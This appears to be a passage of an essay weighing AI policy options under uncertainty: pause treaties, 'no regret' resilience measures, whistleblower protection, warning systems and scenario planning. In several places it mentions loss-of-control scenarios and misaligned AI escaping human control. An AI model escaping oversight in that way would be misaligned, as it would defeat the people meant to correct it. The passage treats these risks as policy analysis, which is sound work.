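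Yudkowsky and Soares write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that never creating smarter-than-human minds would be "a great tragedy", and that the real choice is between rushing and taking the time to do it properly. Yet the treaty they propose has no end date, and Bostrom notes that they suggest using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could help with the transition. That would take decades. People who support a "temporary" global halt may therefore have very different lengths in mind.

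Bostrom mentions a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China suspend their large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. An end date would make a permanent halt less likely, because the pause would expire unless governments acted to extend it. But the pause could also end before researchers had solved anything.

### Who wanted to slow down in 2026

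Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that two of Amodei's competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably to his September essay. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doesn't want AI companies to regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A slower pace can suit the leading company, which is a good reason for someone else to set the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down is wrong.

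President Trump rejected the idea. Condon reports that Trump had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said that others wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China "by a lot". A lead that large would weaken the case against a short pause, since the United States could use some of it for safety work and stay ahead.

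Other opponents care more about freedom than about China. In *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) argues that people worried about extinction have turned philosophical thought experiments into proposals for mass surveillance of researchers. Reece (2026) quotes, but isn't sure he agrees with, the technology newsletter Stratechery, whose writer would rather "roll the dice" than accept national or global regulation of intelligence, because "Surviving isn't everything".

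Someone can raise this objection while accepting both the probability of catastrophe and that a pause would hold. Suppose the loss of freedom under enforcement lowers the pause's score by 30 points whether alignment is easy or hard. A pause certain to hold then scores 60 if alignment is easy and 30 if it is hard, instead of 90 and 60, and is better only if the chance that alignment is hard is above 57%, up from 14.3%. If the loss of freedom lowers the score by 60 points, the pause scores 30 and 0, and going now dominates it, as it did earlier for someone who feared a permanent worldwide tyranny.

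## Policies said to help whatever AI becomes

Some people look for policies that help however AI turns out, so that they don't have to choose between acceleration and a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025). They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, and to change society over decades while people stay in control of it. They admit they could be wrong, so they want policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if their main assumptions fail.

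It is hard to find policies that help whatever AI becomes, because a policy that makes one future safer can make another more dangerous. If AI stays a tool, giving many companies and researchers access to powerful models spreads the benefits and lets more people find flaws. If one of those models could escape human control, the same openness would make it much harder to stop.

### Four groups of policies

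Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience and sort the policies for it into four groups:

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the knowledge and institutions that other policies need, through research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
3. Protecting people more directly, through early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and incentives for defenders to use AI.
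4. Spreading AI and the control over it, through competition, open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one.

They call everything except the last group "no regret". They write that spreading AI would help if it is a normal technology but "might make it harder to control a potential superintelligent AI". They would still pursue those policies cautiously for now, while preparing to change course.

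Spreading AI therefore fails Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, since it could do harm if they are wrong about superintelligence. Suppose open model releases gain 5 points if AI stays normal and lose 45 if it becomes superintelligent. By the break-even formula, they are worthwhile only if the chance of superintelligence is below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably, but anyone who recommends open releases "for now" has to believe that the chance of superintelligence is low enough.

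Being ready to change course helps only with decisions that a government can reverse. For example, a government can merge two regulators, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Regret in a "no regret" policy

"No regret" in policy debates usually means only that a measure is better than doing nothing, so such a policy can still have high regret compared with the best alternative. Suppose a government can spend its entire fixed budget for AI risk in one of three ways, each scored by its gain over doing nothing.

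| Use of the whole budget | AI stays normal | AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning system | 10 | 10 |
| Security for hospitals and power grids | 30 | 2 |
| Alignment research | 3 | 40 |

Each of the three strictly dominates doing nothing. But a government that spends everything on the warning system gives up 20 points if AI stays normal and 30 if it doesn't. If half the money buys half the benefit, splitting the budget between security and research gains 16.5 points in one state and 21 in the other, so the split dominates the warning system. Levi's objection to tossing a coin between large policies doesn't apply, because governments routinely split budgets.

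The answer changes if the warning system is cheap. If it costs only a tenth of the budget, the government can buy it, split the rest and gain about 25 or 29 points. Many of the policies on Narayanan and Kapoor's list are fairly cheap, which is a better argument for them than their being better than doing nothing.

Research on different AI risks competes for money. Narayanan and Kapoor want more funding for research that matters if AI is a normal technology, and call this a healthy compromise. The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within about a decade, objects in its 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that such research already gets far more than its share. By its count, papers at major AI conferences on problems such as bias outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. Both sides think research on AI risks is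 better than nothing, but a funder can't use that agreement to decide which research to pay for.

### Whistleblowers, warnings and defenders

The two camps agree on a good deal. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague, who think superintelligence will more likely than not arrive within a decade. The statement lists actions that all of them consider "sensible in any possible future world", including outside audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

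Agreement between people who disagree so much is good evidence, but they can still all be wrong. They also agreed that AI would probably not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry by mid-2026. So it is worth checking each policy by asking what the alternative is, what the policy costs, when it could do harm and what it might displace.

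Whistleblower protection comes closest to helping whatever AI becomes. It lets employees report a hidden danger without losing their jobs, and it costs a government little. The main alternative, which a government can easily adopt as well, is regular inspection by outside auditors. Auditors may find problems that no employee noticed or dared to report, but they cost more and may see only what a company shows them.

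Whistleblower protection could do harm if it covered publishing any information at all, since a disclosure might help a criminal steal or misuse a dangerous model. Lawmakers can limit this risk by instead protecting reports to a designated office, as long as that office has the staff and legal power to act on them. Whistleblowing would also achieve less if AI systems did most AI research, because fewer employees would see what was happening.

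Early-warning systems are a more doubtful case. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that live indicators need steady funding and skilled analysts, and become occasional check-ins without them. People stop listening to warnings after false alarms, and harm builds up when a system misses a real problem.

A warning system also depends on people reporting incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European reporting duty has important gaps. It illustrates the danger of under-reporting with two incidents that came to light later, one at the software repository RubyGems in May 2026 and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal that June.

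An unreliable warning system can be worse than none if a government trusts it. In the earlier example of going now or pausing for five years, the pause is better if alignment has more than a 14.3% chance of being hard. Suppose a government initially puts this chance at 20%. It believes its warning system would raise an alarm in 50% of cases where alignment is hard and 10% of cases where it is easy. If no alarm comes, the government lowers its estimate to about 12% and goes ahead.

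Now suppose companies report so little that the system actually catches only 10% of the hard cases. Silence is then equally likely whether alignment is hard or easy, so it isn't evidence either way. The chance is still 20%, and the government should have paused, as it would have done without the warning system.

Governments could instead act before a warning comes. *Radical Optionality*, which argues for building up governments' capacity to respond to many possible futures, warns that uncertainty tempts them to delay and that delay has its own risks. A warning system can make that temptation stronger, because monitoring looks like action. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments that are valuable across scenarios, but concedes that many preparations may not mature in time if AI reaches human level between 2026 and 2029. In that case,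 a warning system that takes four years to build would cost money and be finished too late to warn anyone.

The risk of promoting AI for defenders depends a lot on how a government does it. Narayanan and Kapoor list incentives for defenders to adopt AI as "no regret", but they include making AI "widely available for defense" among the policies that might make superintelligence harder to control. A government could pay vetted teams to look for flaws in hospital software, or encourage companies to release a powerful bug-finding model to everyone, including attackers.

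The history of automated tools for finding software flaws gives some support to wide access. For years these tools have found flaws at a scale no person could match. They were free for anyone to use, and they became mainly tools of defence. But finding a flaw helps only if somebody fixes it. A small hospital with nobody to install updates may be less safe once attackers have the same tool, and paying for a technician might protect it better than paying for an AI model.

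Using AI for defence could also do harm if the AI is misaligned, because defenders would be giving it access to the systems they most want to protect. The joint statement's signatories agree that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems. Another danger is that most defenders will buy the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restrictions on AI would leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses, much as the dominance of Microsoft Windows left many computers open to the same worms in the 2000s. That problem would arise even without restrictions if defenders all chose the market leader.

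### Whether resilience is enough

In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published a second essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* It was a response to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, in which the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) concluded that AI is not a normal technology and that its dangers could justify extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling some products.

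Narayanan and Kapoor consider a government's action more extraordinary the more it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They accept that such action is sometimes justified, but think it would work badly for AI. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great cost, because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals catch up with the leading models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, governments would have to go on tightening the rules, perhaps until they were licensing every new model.

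They also think restrictions are brittle. If a government relies on keeping powerful models in a few hands, a single theft or a cheaper training method could defeat the policy and leave the government with no other defence ready. Resilience spreads protection across many defences. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps whether or not the customer used AI.

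The AI Futures Project replies that this works only while AI is roughly as capable as people. It contrasts ordinary computer security with defending yourself against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A good password stops most criminals but not a determined national spy agency. If AI becomes superintelligent and both the attackers' and the defenders' systems are misaligned, nobody has a working defence.

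Narayanan and Kapoor's point about brittleness is a good reason not to rely on restrictions alone. It doesn't show that resilience is better in every future, because a defence that usually fails can still be the best one available. Suppose restrictions have a 40% chance of preventing a catastrophe whatever AI becomes, while resilience has a 60% chance if AI stays normal and 5% if it becomes superintelligent. Resilience is better if AI stays normal, but far worse if it becomes superintelligent. If the two policies succeed or fail independently, using both gives a 76% chance in the first case and 43% in the second. Using both is therefore better than using either alone, unless funding one weakens the other or the restrictions do too much harm of their own.

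The two sides' policies differ less than their slogans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and regard American controls on chip exports as a modest measure. If restrictions can gain only a few months, they want governments to use those months to build resilience. Mengesha, from the other side, holds that prevention still matters most for existential risk, but that extra effort may now do more good if it goes into coordinating a response for when prevention fails, which current policies mostly neglect.

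A bigger problem for resilience is that it needs a government that can pass laws, fund them and get its agencies to work together. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American federal government is bad at all three. They think this is one reason restrictions look attractive, since a president can impose some of them alone. A fair comparison would account for Congress never funding resilience programmes as well as for people getting around restrictions.

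### How far planners have tested AI policies

Planners could check such claims with Robust Decision Making or a similar method. Climate researchers already test policies in a similar way. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembled 100 models of the climate and economy from published work, used them to generate candidate policies, and tested each candidate in all 100 models to find the one with the smallest worst-case regret.

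Work on AI has mostly stopped at proposing such studies. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) makes a general case for these methods, arguing that in a fast-changing world experts should rely less on prediction and more on comparing several models, learning as they go and involving the public. RAND's description of the paper mentions no application to AI and no model run. Supporters have also sketched, but not run, a simulation in which AI companies, governments and citizens respond to one another while a computer searches for policies that hold up in tens of thousands of futures.

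Mengesha's paper on coordination proposes a registry but doesn't run a model. A public authority would keep a library of possible AI crises. Companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file plans for how they would respond to a given crisis and what would trigger that response, and the authority would look for gaps between the plans. He bases the proposal partly on experiments on climate cooperation. When players don't know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, they stop contributing enough to avoid it, even if they all want to avoid it. Knowing what the others will do could make cooperation easier.

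The most developed attempt is by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They collected scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To get a varied set, they picked three features for each kind, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario for each combination. They then rated, by judgement rather than simulation, how well various government capabilities would work in each scenario and what side effects they would have. So far they have rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treat the results as an illustration.

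The "no regret" score is the share of scenarios in which a capability gets at least the middle rating for effectiveness and no worse than the middle rating for side effects. A capability can therefore rank first without helping in every scenario or being harmless. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries scored highest, and stayed near the top under most other rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities that would change the course of the crisis, so the measures that help a little in almost every scenario may not be the ones that stop a disaster. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use passed in 32%, the highest share.

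Mengesha and colleagues also found that responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If any of the 12 were missing, the response would fail. In such a crisis, a government that had bought only the three or four cheapest "no regret" measures might gain nothing from them.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which RAND published in April 2026, makes a similarly broad claim. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than race towards human-level AI or restrict progress. The aim is to avoid disaster from AI "regardless of the course it takes". The strategy draws on how the nuclear powers stabilised their rivalry in the Cold War, and RAND's summary mentions no model run. It faces the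 same questions as the other policies, such as whether a rival might see the new military capabilities as preparation for an attack, which would make conflict more likely.

Two other RAND projects from 2026 did more than propose a strategy, but neither tested policies across a large set of futures. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to work out what countries in an AI race are likely to do. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 officials and experts responded to an imaginary pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus.

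A full study would be much harder for AI than for water. The Inland Empire's planners had rainfall records and a working model of their water supply, but nobody has a tested model of how governments, companies and misaligned AI systems would affect one another. The choice of futures to study would matter as much as it did for the Inland Empire. Every scenario in Mengesha and colleagues' library is a crisis, so their ratings can show which capabilities help in a crisis, but not whether a government would regret paying for them if no crisis came.
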